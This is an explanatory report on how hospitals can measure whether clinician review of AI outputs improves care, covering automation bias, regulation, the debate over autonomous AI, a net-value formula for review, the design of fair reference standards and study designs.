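# Measuring whether clinician review of AI outputs adds value

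## Clinician review of AI outputs and why its value is disputed

In clinician review, or sign-off, a doctor, nurse or other licensed professional checks an AI system's output and approves, changes or rejects it before it takes effect. Hospitals usually require this step, and clinicians have more and more to check. The magazine interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026) reports that 81% of doctors in a March 2026 American Medical Association (AMA) survey said they use AI in their work, and that the number who do so has doubled since 2023.

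The AI outputs that clinicians review include text, such as replies to patients' messages and visit notes, as well as alerts, risk scores, diagnoses (often from scans), prescriptions and treatment plans. Some are regulated and others are not. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) points out that risk scores in emergency departments are often built in-house and unregulated, while diagnostic AI in radiology counts as medical device software. Generative AI in primary care, which writes text, is often a general-purpose product that no medical regulator oversees. In each case a hospital can have a clinician review the output, but people disagree sharply about whether that review improves the result.

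### From AI output to approval

Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an ordinary case in which an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees a small lump that looks like a benign cyst. An AI tool marks it as highly suspicious for cancer.

The endocrinologist must now approve or reject that flag. Approving it means sending the patient for a biopsy, in which a doctor takes cells from the lump for testing. Rejecting the AI's recommendation is called an override, and it requires the endocrinologist to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the lump later proves to be cancer, the endocrinologist may also face a lawsuit over the delay. Approving the flag is easier, even though it may put the patient through a needless procedure.

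Suppose the endocrinologist looks at the image again, hesitates and approves the flag, but the biopsy finds a harmless cyst. An AI output is right if it agrees with the reference standard, the independent judgement or later fact used to check it, and wrong if it disagrees. Here the reference standard is the biopsy, so the output was wrong. A wrong output is a false flag if the tool flags a disease the patient doesn't have, and a miss if it doesn't flag a disease the patient does have.

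The endocrinologist was competent and had the right first impression, but abandoned it because of the tool's output. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance for software makers, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), distinguishes errors of commission, where the clinician follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because nothing prompted action. The endocrinologist's mistake about the cyst was an error of commission. Missing a real cancer because the tool didn't flag it would have been an error of omission. FDA adds that urgency makes automation bias worse, since the clinician has no time to consider other information.

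### What a signature leaves open

The counterfactual of a review is what would have happened if nobody had reviewed the output. In the thyroid case, the patient went to biopsy after the review, but the flag would have sent them there anyway, so the review changed nothing. An override would have spared the patient the biopsy. But if the lump had been cancer, an override would have delayed treatment, and the patient would have done better without a reviewer.

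Judging a review requires comparing the result if the AI output took effect exactly as produced (AI alone) with the result after a clinician reviewed that same output (AI plus clinician). In everyday practice only the second result occurs, which is why the usual reassurances about review are weak.

A signature shows that a licensed clinician accepted responsibility, but it looks the same whether the clinician studied the scan for ten minutes or clicked through in two seconds.

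A high approval rate does not show that clinician review adds value. Suppose an AI system drafts 100 replies to patients, of which 95 are right and 5 are wrong. One reviewer approves 97 and corrects 3 of the wrong ones, leaving 98 right replies. A second reviewer also approves 97 but introduces errors into 3 right replies, leaving 92. A third approves all 100 without reading them, leaving 95 right replies, the same as without review.

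Complaints have the same problem, since they will be rare if the AI rarely errs, whatever the reviewer does. Patients also can't complain about mistakes they don't notice. Someone who has an unnecessary biopsy and hears that the lump was harmless will probably just feel relieved.

Several critics think that clinicians often approve AI outputs without much scrutiny. In *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) write that oversight often becomes "superficial reviews and cursory approvals" under time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints. In a commentary summarized in the Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program's *Comment*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen list what a reviewer would need: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. Both pieces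 are arguments rather than measurements. The list is sensible, but a hospital could provide everything on it and still not know whether its reviewers improve anything.

### Who relies on review as a safeguard

In the United States, clinician review can affect whether FDA regulates decision-support software as a medical device. Federal law excludes such software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. FDA's January 2026 guidance, which is not binding, also describes software that FDA does not intend to hold to device requirements even though it offers only a single recommendation. One example is a program that proposes a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment. A clinician should then review, revise and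 finalize the plan.

FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the recommendation independently. It recommends that developers explain how the software works, what data it is based on and which inputs are missing for the patient, and it notes that some developers may need to run usability tests. But the criterion concerns whether a clinician *can* review the recommendation, and none of the four criteria requires evidence that reviewed decisions turn out better than unreviewed ones.

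FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sketches a "competency assessment" for the software, loosely modelled on how physicians train and qualify. Such an assessment might one day reduce how much depends on the reviewer. FDA describes the paper as a basis for discussion, not as draft or final guidance.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to the systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The article calls this tendency automation bias, and it is unusual for a law to name a psychological bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the provision concentrates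 on the companies that provide AI and does too little about design and working conditions as causes of the bias. That criticism seems right, because a doctor who is aware of automation bias may still have too many messages to check each one carefully.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues list the World Health Organization, the FDA and the EU among the bodies that recommend that clinicians review and approve an AI output before anyone acts on it. They think this policy rests on the fragile assumption that clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention can also reliably catch the errors of complex software.

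Professional bodies take an even firmer position. In June 2026 the AMA adopted policies stating that AI should be an assistive tool, never an autonomous decision-maker, and that physician oversight is essential wherever AI is used in patient care. AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework from August, keeps physicians responsible for weighing evidence, uncertainty and risk in light of each patient's circumstances and goals. The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents internal medicine specialists, said in ACP (2024) that AI should not replace physician decision-making, and ACP (2026) announced an ethics paper along the same lines. According to the summary in Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026), that paper holds that AI cannot be accountable to patients and warns of deskilling, the loss of clinical skill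 through overreliance on AI, especially among trainees.

Clinician sign-off can serve accountability as well as accuracy, and the two reasons are often confused. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports the view of the physicians Parsons and Rodman that a human should accept the risk and take responsibility for the outcome, however accurate AI becomes. If they are right, a hospital might reasonably keep a sign-off that corrects nothing, but it should stop describing that sign-off as a way of catching errors.

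### The argument that review makes care worse

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published an essay that attacks the safeguard head-on. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Generative AI already rivals or beats physicians at five mental tasks: eliciting relevant information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
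2. Where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than humans and AI together.
3. AI is improving quickly, while doctors who lean on it lose their edge, so the gap will grow.
4. Keeping a clinician in the loop to correct AI errors will therefore probably make results worse.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. One explanation for that step is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports, from the essay, that this tendency appears in roughly 75% of studies on the topic and is strongest among highly trained experts. Algorithm aversion leads reviewers to change correct outputs, whereas automation bias leads them to approve wrong ones, and the same doctor can make both errors.

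Emanuel told Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can introduce errors of their own. At that accuracy, 1 of every 1,000 outputs is wrong. A reviewer who fixes that output but spoils 2 of the other 999 leaves one more wrong output than if nobody had looked. The more accurate the AI, the fewer errors a reviewer can introduce before review increases the total. But the rate of 2 in 999 is hypothetical, and the calculation counts all errors equally, even though the one caught might have been fatal and the two introduced trivial.

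The second step need not always hold either, because it generalizes from past experiments, chiefly a meta-analysis that pooled 106 of them. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI overall can still help by having information the AI lacks, for instance that the patient stopped taking the tablets last week. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI alone can beat doctors who have access to the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, and that this contradicts the old maxim in medical computing that a human plus a computer beats either one alone. But it notes that many of the participants had never used advanced generative AI. Inexperience may therefore explain some of the shortfall.

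Two of the four authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings, and criticizes some of the press coverage for treating an opinion piece as new research. These financial ties are good reasons to read the evidence carefully, but they don't make the argument wrong. The AMA also has an interest in the dispute, because it represents the people whose role is in question.

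The most common reply concerns the evidence. According to Southwick, the cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the studies were not of real-world medicine and that the essay's claim "remains unproven". epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) likewise argues that nearly all the data come from written cases and simulated tasks, and that live encounters add a known source of failure, the exchange of information between model and user. The essay's authors concede that few of the studies took place in real clinics, and Emanuel blames the rules on liability, regulation and payment for obstructing such research.

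This is a strong objection to acting on the essay now, but it doesn't show that review works, because the shortage of live comparisons leaves defenders of sign-off with just as little proof. Epocrates notes that newer models have already replaced the ones in these studies, so the first step of the essay's argument is probably easier to believe today than the studies alone suggest. The physician Prasad finds it "absolutely possible" that doctor plus AI is or will be worse than AI alone, and is surprised that anyone would disagree.

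Other replies hold that accuracy is too narrow a target. Ranji draws on decades of hospital quality improvement, in which better scores on measurable steps often did not lead to better care (*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*). Ranji cites a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI decision support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure, the main clinical outcome. The trial is more relevant to what should be measured than to whether review helps. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) grants that AI will learn to make sense of messy real cases, but thinks the essay gives too little weight to what physicians bring beyond diagnosis and choice of treatment. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" because health care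 is delivered to people (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*).

These points are good ones about a visit to the doctor, but they are much weaker when a clinician approves a drafted note at the end of a shift, with no patient in the room to comfort or persuade. Most of the argument about sign-off concerns cases like this, where a hospital can measure the effect of review.

### Four ways to find out

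The most direct way to measure what clinician review adds is to compare AI alone with AI plus clinician on the same cases, against the same reference standard. Investigators can also insert deliberate mistakes, called seeded errors, into outputs and count how many the reviewers find. For drafted messages and notes, they can measure how much clinicians change the AI's text before it goes out. For alerts and recommendations, they can track what happens to patients whose clinicians overrode the AI.

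## Defining the effect of review and judging who was right

Review can fix wrong outputs but also spoil right ones, so any measure of it has to count both. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a research seminar on human oversight, likewise describes effective oversight as reducing both the risks from the AI and those that human intervention introduces.

### The net value of a review

The calculation needs five quantities and a cost:

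- e, the AI's error rate, is the share of its outputs that are wrong.
- c, the catch rate, is the share of wrong outputs that review turns into right ones.
- k, the damage rate, is the share of right outputs that review turns into wrong ones.
- H is the harm that one catch avoids.
- h is the harm that one spoiled output does.

An average output has a chance e of being wrong and, if it is wrong, a chance c that the reviewer fixes it. Review therefore gains e·c·H per output. The output also has a chance 1 − e of being right, and then a chance k that the reviewer spoils it, which loses (1 − e)·k·h. Reviewers' time costs something too, so:

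net value of review per output = e·c·H − (1 − e)·k·h − cost

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, and a reviewer fixes 35% of the wrong ones and spoils 1% of the right ones. For now, this example ignores time and treats all errors as equally harmful. If the AI is wrong 7% of the time, the reviewer fixes 24.5 of the 70 wrong outputs and spoils 9.3 of the 930 right ones. Review therefore leaves 15.2 fewer wrong outputs than the AI alone.

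If the same reviewer checks 1,000 outputs from a better AI that is wrong only 2% of the time, the reviewer fixes 7 of the 20 wrong outputs but makes 9.8 of the 980 right ones wrong. That leaves 2.8 more wrong outputs than without review. Emanuel makes this argument about very accurate AI, and the formula gives the error rate below which review adds more errors than it removes.

If both kinds of error are equally harmful and we ignore the time review takes, review breaks even when e·c = (1 − e)·k. Solving for e gives a break-even error rate of k / (c + k), which here is 0.01 / 0.36, or about 2.8%. Review does more harm than good when the error rate is below that.

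The break-even point depends only on the ratio of c to k, so it is the same for a reviewer who catches 70% of errors and spoils 2% of right outputs. Catching every error would lower it only to 1% if the reviewer still spoiled 1% of right outputs. Cutting the damage rate to 0.1% would lower it to 0.3%, even at the original catch rate. So for a good AI system, teaching reviewers when to leave an output alone may be more useful than teaching them to find more errors.

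### How harm and time move the break-even

In general, the break-even error rate is (k·h + cost) / (c·H + k·h). All the terms need a common unit, such as money or a harm score. The table uses minutes of work, keeps the 35% catch rate and 1% damage rate, and starts by assuming that an error adds an hour of work for somebody later.

| Harm a catch avoids | Harm a spoiled output does | Review time | Break-even error rate |
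|---|---|---|---|
| 60 min | 60 min | none | 2.8% |
| 600 min | 60 min | none | 0.3% |
| 60 min | 180 min | none | 7.9% |
| 60 min | 60 min | 2 min | 12.0% |
| 600 min | 60 min | 2 min | 1.2% |

If the errors that reviewers catch are ten times as bad as the ones they introduce, review is worthwhile even when the AI is wrong only 0.3% of the time. If the errors they introduce are three times as bad as the ones they catch, review does harm even when the AI is wrong 7% of the time. Spending two minutes reading each output greatly affects whether review is worthwhile when errors are minor, but matters much less when they are serious.

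H should be the average harm of the errors that reviewers catch. A reviewer who fixes spelling errors and misses wrong doses has a decent catch rate but a very low H.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives a similar threshold from time alone. In one example, a worker takes an average of five minutes to find an error when a draft contains one and ten to fix it, while a missed error results in 600 lost minutes. Checking is then not worthwhile if fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. The model assumes that every repair is sound, so it has no damage term, and adding one would raise the threshold.

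Lijo's model also shows that a reviewer's catch rate depends on the AI's error rate, so it should not be treated as a fixed trait. A worker who knows the AI's error rate and sensibly balances time against risk will check less as the AI improves. In the example, the worker misses errors in 0.85% of drafts whether the AI is wrong 7% of the time or 2%, so the catch rate falls from about 88% to about 58%. A better AI therefore makes the work faster without reducing missed errors, until it is good enough that the worker stops checking.

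People may do worse than this sensible worker. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing high-stakes AI output, points out that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. Misplaced trust also leads to missed errors, at least in AI reviewers. Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs against company filings, and told it that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none.

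If the catch rate in the worked example fell from 35% to 20% as the AI improved, the break-even would rise from 2.8% to 4.8%. A hospital should therefore measure its reviewers again when it adopts a newer model.

Measuring the error rate also takes work. By the standard formula Lijo uses, a hospital would have to audit 107 outputs and find no errors to say with 95% confidence that the AI's error rate was below 2.8%.

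### Compared with what?

The measured effect of review can depend entirely on which counterfactual the evaluator chooses. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians examined 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics where clinicians could ask an AI for advice on their notes. The physicians judged 115 of the AI's responses (7.8%) potentially harmful. Clinicians did not act on 48 of those (42%). In another 13 records (0.9%), clinicians introduced a risk that the AI had not suggested.

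These figures look like the worked example, and 48 catches minus 13 new risks is a gain of 35. But in 362 records, the clinician continued with a potentially harmful plan even though the AI had given helpful guidance. If "AI alone" means that the guidance would have taken effect, those 362 records count as damage, and the gain of 35 becomes a loss of 327. Neither number is a true review effect, because these clinicians were getting advice on their own plans, not signing off drafts. But the same records can show either a gain or a loss, depending on what "AI alone" means.

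A hospital that wants to know whether sign-off improves its AI's outputs should compare sign-off with no review. Only this comparison, which is the one in the formula, measures the review effect.

A hospital can usually have clinicians check some outputs instead of dropping review entirely, and then it needs to compare full review with this lighter review. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested a similar approach outside medicine, with people and an AI rating factual accuracy. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, and people deciding by majority vote were right 80.6% of the time. When people rated only the cases where the AI had low confidence, combined accuracy rose to 89.3%, so reviewers who were less accurate than the AI overall still improved the results. This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, which a hospital would have to test on its own system.

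Comparing clinicians with a different checker, such as a second AI model, is a way to decide who should do the checking. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI scribes (software that drafts visit notes from recordings), cites a vendor's preprint in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The gap is large, but the vendor has an interest in reporting one, and a checker that flags more notes may also raise more false alarms.

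Automated checkers also miss errors, especially omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges pairs of notes, one sound and one with a single flaw. When the flaw was added or altered content, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the judge's design. When the flaw was a missing fact, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Since published audits find that most scribe errors are omissions, a hospital shouldn't replace clinician reviewers with an AI judge based on an overall score.

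Comparing how clinicians perform with and without AI shows a hospital whether to introduce the AI, but not whether clinician review improves on the AI's output. People mistake this comparison for a test of review more often than any other. Suppose clinicians are right in 90 cases out of 100 on their own and in 94 with AI, while the AI alone would have been right in 96. Using the AI then helps clinicians get four more cases right, but their review leads to two more errors than using the AI alone.

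Two large Kenyan studies made this comparison. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) found fewer errors among clinicians with access to the tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) reports the randomized trial that Ranji cites. Neither study tested the AI acting alone, so they don't measure what review added.

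### What the formula leaves out

The formula omits accountability, the other reason for sign-off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition it calls tracing, which is met when people can trace a system's behaviour to a human who understood and could influence it, and so can hold somebody responsible. A clinician who reads a draft and could have rejected it meets that condition, but one who approves 200 drafts unread probably doesn't, so accountability isn't a reason to keep a sign-off if nobody reads the drafts.

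Patients may also trust a message more if they know a doctor has read it. A hospital can ask them, and it should report the answer separately from H. It can then use the formula to weigh accountability and trust against any extra errors that result from review. With the better AI in the worked example, review leads to 2.8 more wrong outputs per 1,000 and takes up the reviewers' time.

### Why the signed version can't be the answer key

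Every term in the formula depends on knowing which outputs were right. The version that the clinician signed is useless as a reference standard for this purpose, although it is the most convenient one because the hospital already has it for every output.

In the earlier example, the better AI gets 20 of 1,000 outputs wrong. The reviewer fixes 7 of these, misses 13, and makes 9.8 correct outputs wrong. If the signed version counts as the truth, all 16.8 changes count as catches, even the 9.8 that introduced errors. The 13 missed errors count as correct outputs because the AI and the signed version agree on them. Review therefore appears to raise accuracy from 98.3% to 100%, but true accuracy falls from 98.0% to 97.7%. Any reviewer would score 100% on this test, because it compares the signed version with itself.

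Asking reviewers whether their edits mattered is only a little better. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a system that interviews patients and drafts notes for a physician to edit and authorise. In 40% of instances, the physicians believed they had a clinically significant reason to edit. But independent evaluators who compared the edited and unedited notes found no statistically significant improvement in quality of care.

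A different clinician's text isn't a reliable reference standard either. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The most common problem was a missing fact, so an evaluator who scored AI notes against these would penalise the AI for including things the patient had said.

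One solution is to go back to the transcript, list the facts it establishes and check each note against the list. The method's developers tested it on consultations they had written themselves, and it recovered 646 of 650 known facts. Some of those facts don't belong in a good short note, so somebody still has to decide which ones matter. But a hospital that records visits can check both drafts and signed notes this way, without favouring either.

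A reference standard can also be biased towards the AI. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI. The AI had been trained on labels from a public image collection, and the first answer key used labels from the same collection. By that key, AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%.

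One radiologist and two radiology trainees then graded the images without seeing the labels, the AI's answers or the students' answers. They found 23 of the 50 images indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8% with AI help, which was not statistically significant. Fewer images make significance harder to reach, but the gain also halved.

The likely mechanism is that when the labels miss a case of disease, an AI trained on them may miss it too. The labels then count a student who agrees with the AI as right and one who spots the disease as wrong. The participants were students, but the same problem would affect clinicians, whose correct overrides would be recorded as harmful.

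### Building a fair reference standard

A fair standard depends mainly on adjudicators who took no part in the review and do not know which version the clinician edited. The hospital gives them the AI draft and the signed version in the same layout, in random order, with names and tracked changes removed. Lijo adds that the audit should come after the work is finished and should treat both arms of a comparison alike. Where the clinician changed nothing, one rating should count for both versions, because inconsistent adjudicators would otherwise rate identical texts differently.

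*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) gives a detailed example: ClinTraj, an audit of AI systems that make a series of decisions about a patient. The team replayed 300 cases: 96 heart patients from a Chinese hospital, 96 from a US database and 108 teaching cases. At each checkpoint, an AI system saw only the evidence available by then and recommended tests, treatment and whether to keep the patient in hospital.

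Three people with clinical backgrounds, drawn from a pool of ten, independently rated each decision in a sample of these cases without knowing which AI system had made it. The median of their ratings became the reference standard unless the ratings differed widely. For example, harm ratings of 1, 1 and 2 gave a 1, but ratings of 0, 1 and 3 went to a senior physician, because a 3 could mean a risk of death and the median would hide it. About 23% of decisions met the criteria for referral. The senior physicians also checked a random tenth of the rest, and their review moved only 2% of those across a threshold that mattered.

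ClinTraj rates harm separately from correctness. The validity scale runs from 2 (acceptable) through 1 (suboptimal but defensible) to 0 (unacceptable). The harm scale has four levels:

- 0: no foreseeable harm
- 1: mild harm, such as a minor side effect or an unnecessary low-risk test
- 2: moderate harm, such as a delay in treatment that lets the patient deteriorate
- 3: severe harm, such as a risk of death or permanent injury

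Decisions rated 2 or 3 for harm count as potentially unsafe. Ratings for correctness and harm often diverge. An unjustified blood test may be unacceptable but almost harmless, while a defensible operation can still carry real risk. The net-value formula requires separate ratings because correctness determines c and k, while harm determines H and h.

Hindsight bias is harder to prevent. Knowing a patient's final diagnosis helps raters notice risks that the AI overlooked, but it also makes the right answer look obvious. ClinTraj's raters knew the diagnosis, so the team showed them the evidence in time order and locked each rating before opening the next checkpoint. The team also instructed raters to accept reasonable alternatives, not to penalise a system for missing a diagnosis before the evidence supported it, and to give a high harm rating only when that particular patient could credibly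 have come to harm.

A side experiment shows why such rules are necessary. When the team gave AI systems the complete record, including results from later days, 90.9% of their intermediate decisions named the final diagnosis, but an AI judge found only 41.9% of them defensible given the information available at the time. Scoring by the final diagnosis alone would have rewarded many decisions that the judge considered unjustified.

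### When a later fact can settle it

Sometimes a later test result shows who was right. In the thyroid case, the biopsy showed that the AI's flag was wrong. A result like this is better than a panel's opinion for deciding whether a diagnosis was correct. It is less useful for judging a recommendation, because sending a suspicious lump for biopsy can be reasonable even if the lump turns out to be harmless.

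Later facts are also patchy. If the endocrinologist had overridden the flag, there would have been no biopsy and perhaps no answer for years.

The most important outcomes are rare. The Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues measured treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts, and only about 2% of patients had it. Detecting a modest difference in a rarer outcome, such as death or a hospital stay, could require more than 100,000 patients.

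A good outcome can also follow a bad decision. In ClinTraj's Chinese hospital cases, 55.2% of the runs that reached an acceptable final diagnosis included at least one potentially unsafe decision. So hospitals should collect later facts wherever they exist, but will still need adjudicators for most messages, notes and treatment plans.

### When a correction leads to new harm

ClinTraj also tested how an AI system responds to being told it has made a mistake. The team stopped each run at the system's first serious error and restarted it from that point with different feedback. Some restarts got no feedback, some got only an instruction to reconsider because the decision "was not accepted", and others got a structured correction that stated the problem, the right action and the reason for it. Raters then judged the system's next two decisions without knowing which feedback it had received.

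The original error went away after 73.6% of structured corrections, against 24.8% of bare rejections. But new, unrelated and potentially unsafe elements appeared after 30.2% of structured corrections, against 19.7% of bare rejections. They also appeared in 16.0% of cases with no feedback, so most of the new problems after a bare rejection would probably have appeared anyway. Only 39.6% of structured corrections led to a safe recovery, meaning that the error was fixed, the next decision was defensible and no new danger appeared.

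The 30.2% is not a damage rate for clinicians, because no clinician edited anything. A model drafted the corrections, and AI systems produced the new decisions after receiving feedback. The original outputs were also wrong, whereas k describes what happens to correct ones. Raters thought that only 9% of the corrections introduced a new risk. The team suspects instead that the systems kept applying a correction after new evidence had made it out of date.

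The result is still a good reason to check for more than whether the original error was fixed. An evaluation limited to that error would have rated the structured correction far higher and missed its side effects. It could also miss that a clinician who corrected a dose in a note had deleted the allergy warning next to it.

### How much disagreement between raters costs

Even careful raters often disagree, especially about harm. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa (κ), which is 0 when raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Korom and colleagues found κ of only 0.22 to 0.29 between physicians on whether a visit contained an error. In a ClinTraj pilot, all ten raters judged the same 50 decisions, and κ was 0.28 for whether there was an error, 0.16 for whether it was potentially unsafe and 0.04 for whether it was unacceptable. In the main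 ClinTraj audit, Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, was 0.63 for the final diagnosis but only 0.28 for validity and 0.23 for harm.

Random disagreement between raters doesn't favour either side, but it makes real effects look smaller. In the first worked example, review cut the share of wrong outputs from 7% to about 5.5%. Suppose each rater misses 30% of the wrong outputs and wrongly faults 10% of the right ones. If two such raters made their errors independently, they would agree with a κ of about 0.19, which is close to what these studies found. They would report error rates of 14.2% without review and 13.3% with it, so the measured difference would be 0.9 points instead of the real 1.5.

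That means a study has to be much larger. With perfect raters and a separate set of outputs for each arm, an evaluator would need about 4,000 outputs per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. With the imperfect raters, the evaluator would need about 22,000 per arm, or about 8,000 if each output were judged by the majority verdict of three of them.

Judging both the original and reviewed versions of the same outputs reduces the number of outputs needed by far more. If clinicians' only changes were correcting errors and introducing new ones, about 2,100 outputs would be enough, even with one imperfect rater per version. Clinicians also reword outputs for no medical reason, so the true number would be higher.

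Training and clear rules also help graders agree. Fox and colleagues found that two AI models had a κ of 0.18 when grading how serious the same details were. With a written rubric, κ was 0.66, although the second test used a different pair of models and more items. When two clinicians applied the rubric to separate findings, 25 of their 32 grades matched the ones already assigned, and the other seven were one grade off.

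In the Kenyan safety study, Agweyu and colleagues gave their raters a half-day workshop and a test on 30 records, which all of them passed. But one rater still raised 10 of the 37 concerns classed as major. If that rater had judged mostly edited notes, review would have looked dangerous. An evaluator should therefore give every rater equal numbers of edited and unedited versions.

An AI judge may be a poor replacement for the raters, even though it applies one standard throughout. ClinTraj's AI judge rated 50% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the physician standard. An AI judge can still help sort through thousands of outputs. The ClinTraj team used its judge's ratings to help choose cases for people to examine, then used the physicians' ratings to correct the judge's overall rates.

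## Comparing AI alone with AI plus clinician

An evaluator can compare AI alone with AI plus clinician in two main ways. In a paired design, raters score each output before and after review. In a multi-arm study, clinicians work through cases with and without AI, and the AI works through the same cases alone. The paired design is much closer to how clinicians sign off on AI outputs, but most published evidence comes from multi-arm studies in which the AI gave advice and the clinician wrote the answer.

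### How to run a paired comparison

A paired comparison has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of AI outputs and save each one exactly as the AI produced it.
2. Let clinicians review the outputs with their usual tools and in their usual time, and save the signed versions.
3. Ask independent raters to judge both versions without knowing which is which.
4. Count the wrong drafts that review made right and the right drafts that it made wrong.

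Suppose the raters judge 40 of 500 drafts wrong, and review fixes 14 of those but spoils 6 of the other 460. The catch rate is 35%, the damage rate is 1.3%, and review raises the share of right outputs by 1.6 percentage points. Only the 20 outputs that review fixed or spoiled help show whether it does more good than harm. If each of those changes were equally likely to be a fix or an error, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12% of the time, so 500 drafts are too few here to tell whether review helps or hurts.

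Each case appears on both sides of the comparison, so a sample with many hard cases doesn't favor either side. The design also costs little, since a hospital whose software keeps the original drafts already has both the AI's version and the clinician's.

The main danger is that clinicians will probably read more carefully if they know raters will score their edits, so outputs they signed last month are better material than outputs from a special session. Raters can also misjudge a good edit if they see only the medical record. For example, a clinician may have changed a dose because the patient phoned that morning, and the change would look like a mistake to a rater who didn't know about the call. The evaluator should ask clinicians what they knew that wasn't in the record, and give raters that information along with the original and edited outputs.

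A paired comparison doesn't measure how well the clinicians would have done without AI, but a hospital doesn't need to know that to decide whether to keep clinician sign-off.

### How to run a multi-arm study

The steps here are different:

1. Collect a set of cases and agree on a reference standard for each.
2. Randomly assign clinicians to work with or without the AI, or have every clinician do some cases each way.
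3. Run the AI alone on the same cases, with the same information and instructions. Run it several times per case, because its answers vary.
4. Put all the answers into one format, and have graders score them without knowing who or what wrote them.

The clinicians' score with AI minus the AI's own score is the closest this design comes to the review effect.

Randomly assigning clinicians to arms keeps the better doctors from ending up mostly in one arm. Having every clinician work in every arm removes differences in skill more completely, but a doctor who has just read a thorough AI answer may write a more thorough plan for the next case, even without AI. Evaluators can vary the order of the arms to balance this effect, but they can't get rid of it.

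The AI-alone arm is easy to get wrong. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 that proposed seven next steps for each case, while clinicians could list only three. The graders counted only the AI's first three, although nobody had told it to list its best ones first. This may have lowered its score.

### Allowing for cases nested within clinicians

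Results from the same clinician tend to be similar. If 20 clinicians review 50 outputs each, the evaluator has 1,000 reviews but only 20 reviewers, and a reviewer who approves everything contributes 50 approvals. An analysis that treats the 1,000 reviews as independent observations will make the result look more certain than it is.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much of the variation in results comes from differences between clinicians. With m reviews per clinician, 1,000 reviews carry about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Even if ρ is only 0.05, 1,000 reviews from 20 clinicians reviewing 50 outputs each are equivalent to about 290 independent reviews. If 100 clinicians review 10 outputs each, the equivalent is about 690. Recruiting more reviewers therefore usually helps more than giving each one more outputs to review.

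For a paired comparison, a simple model describes how much the score changes when clinician i reviews output j:

change = β + uᵢ + vⱼ + error

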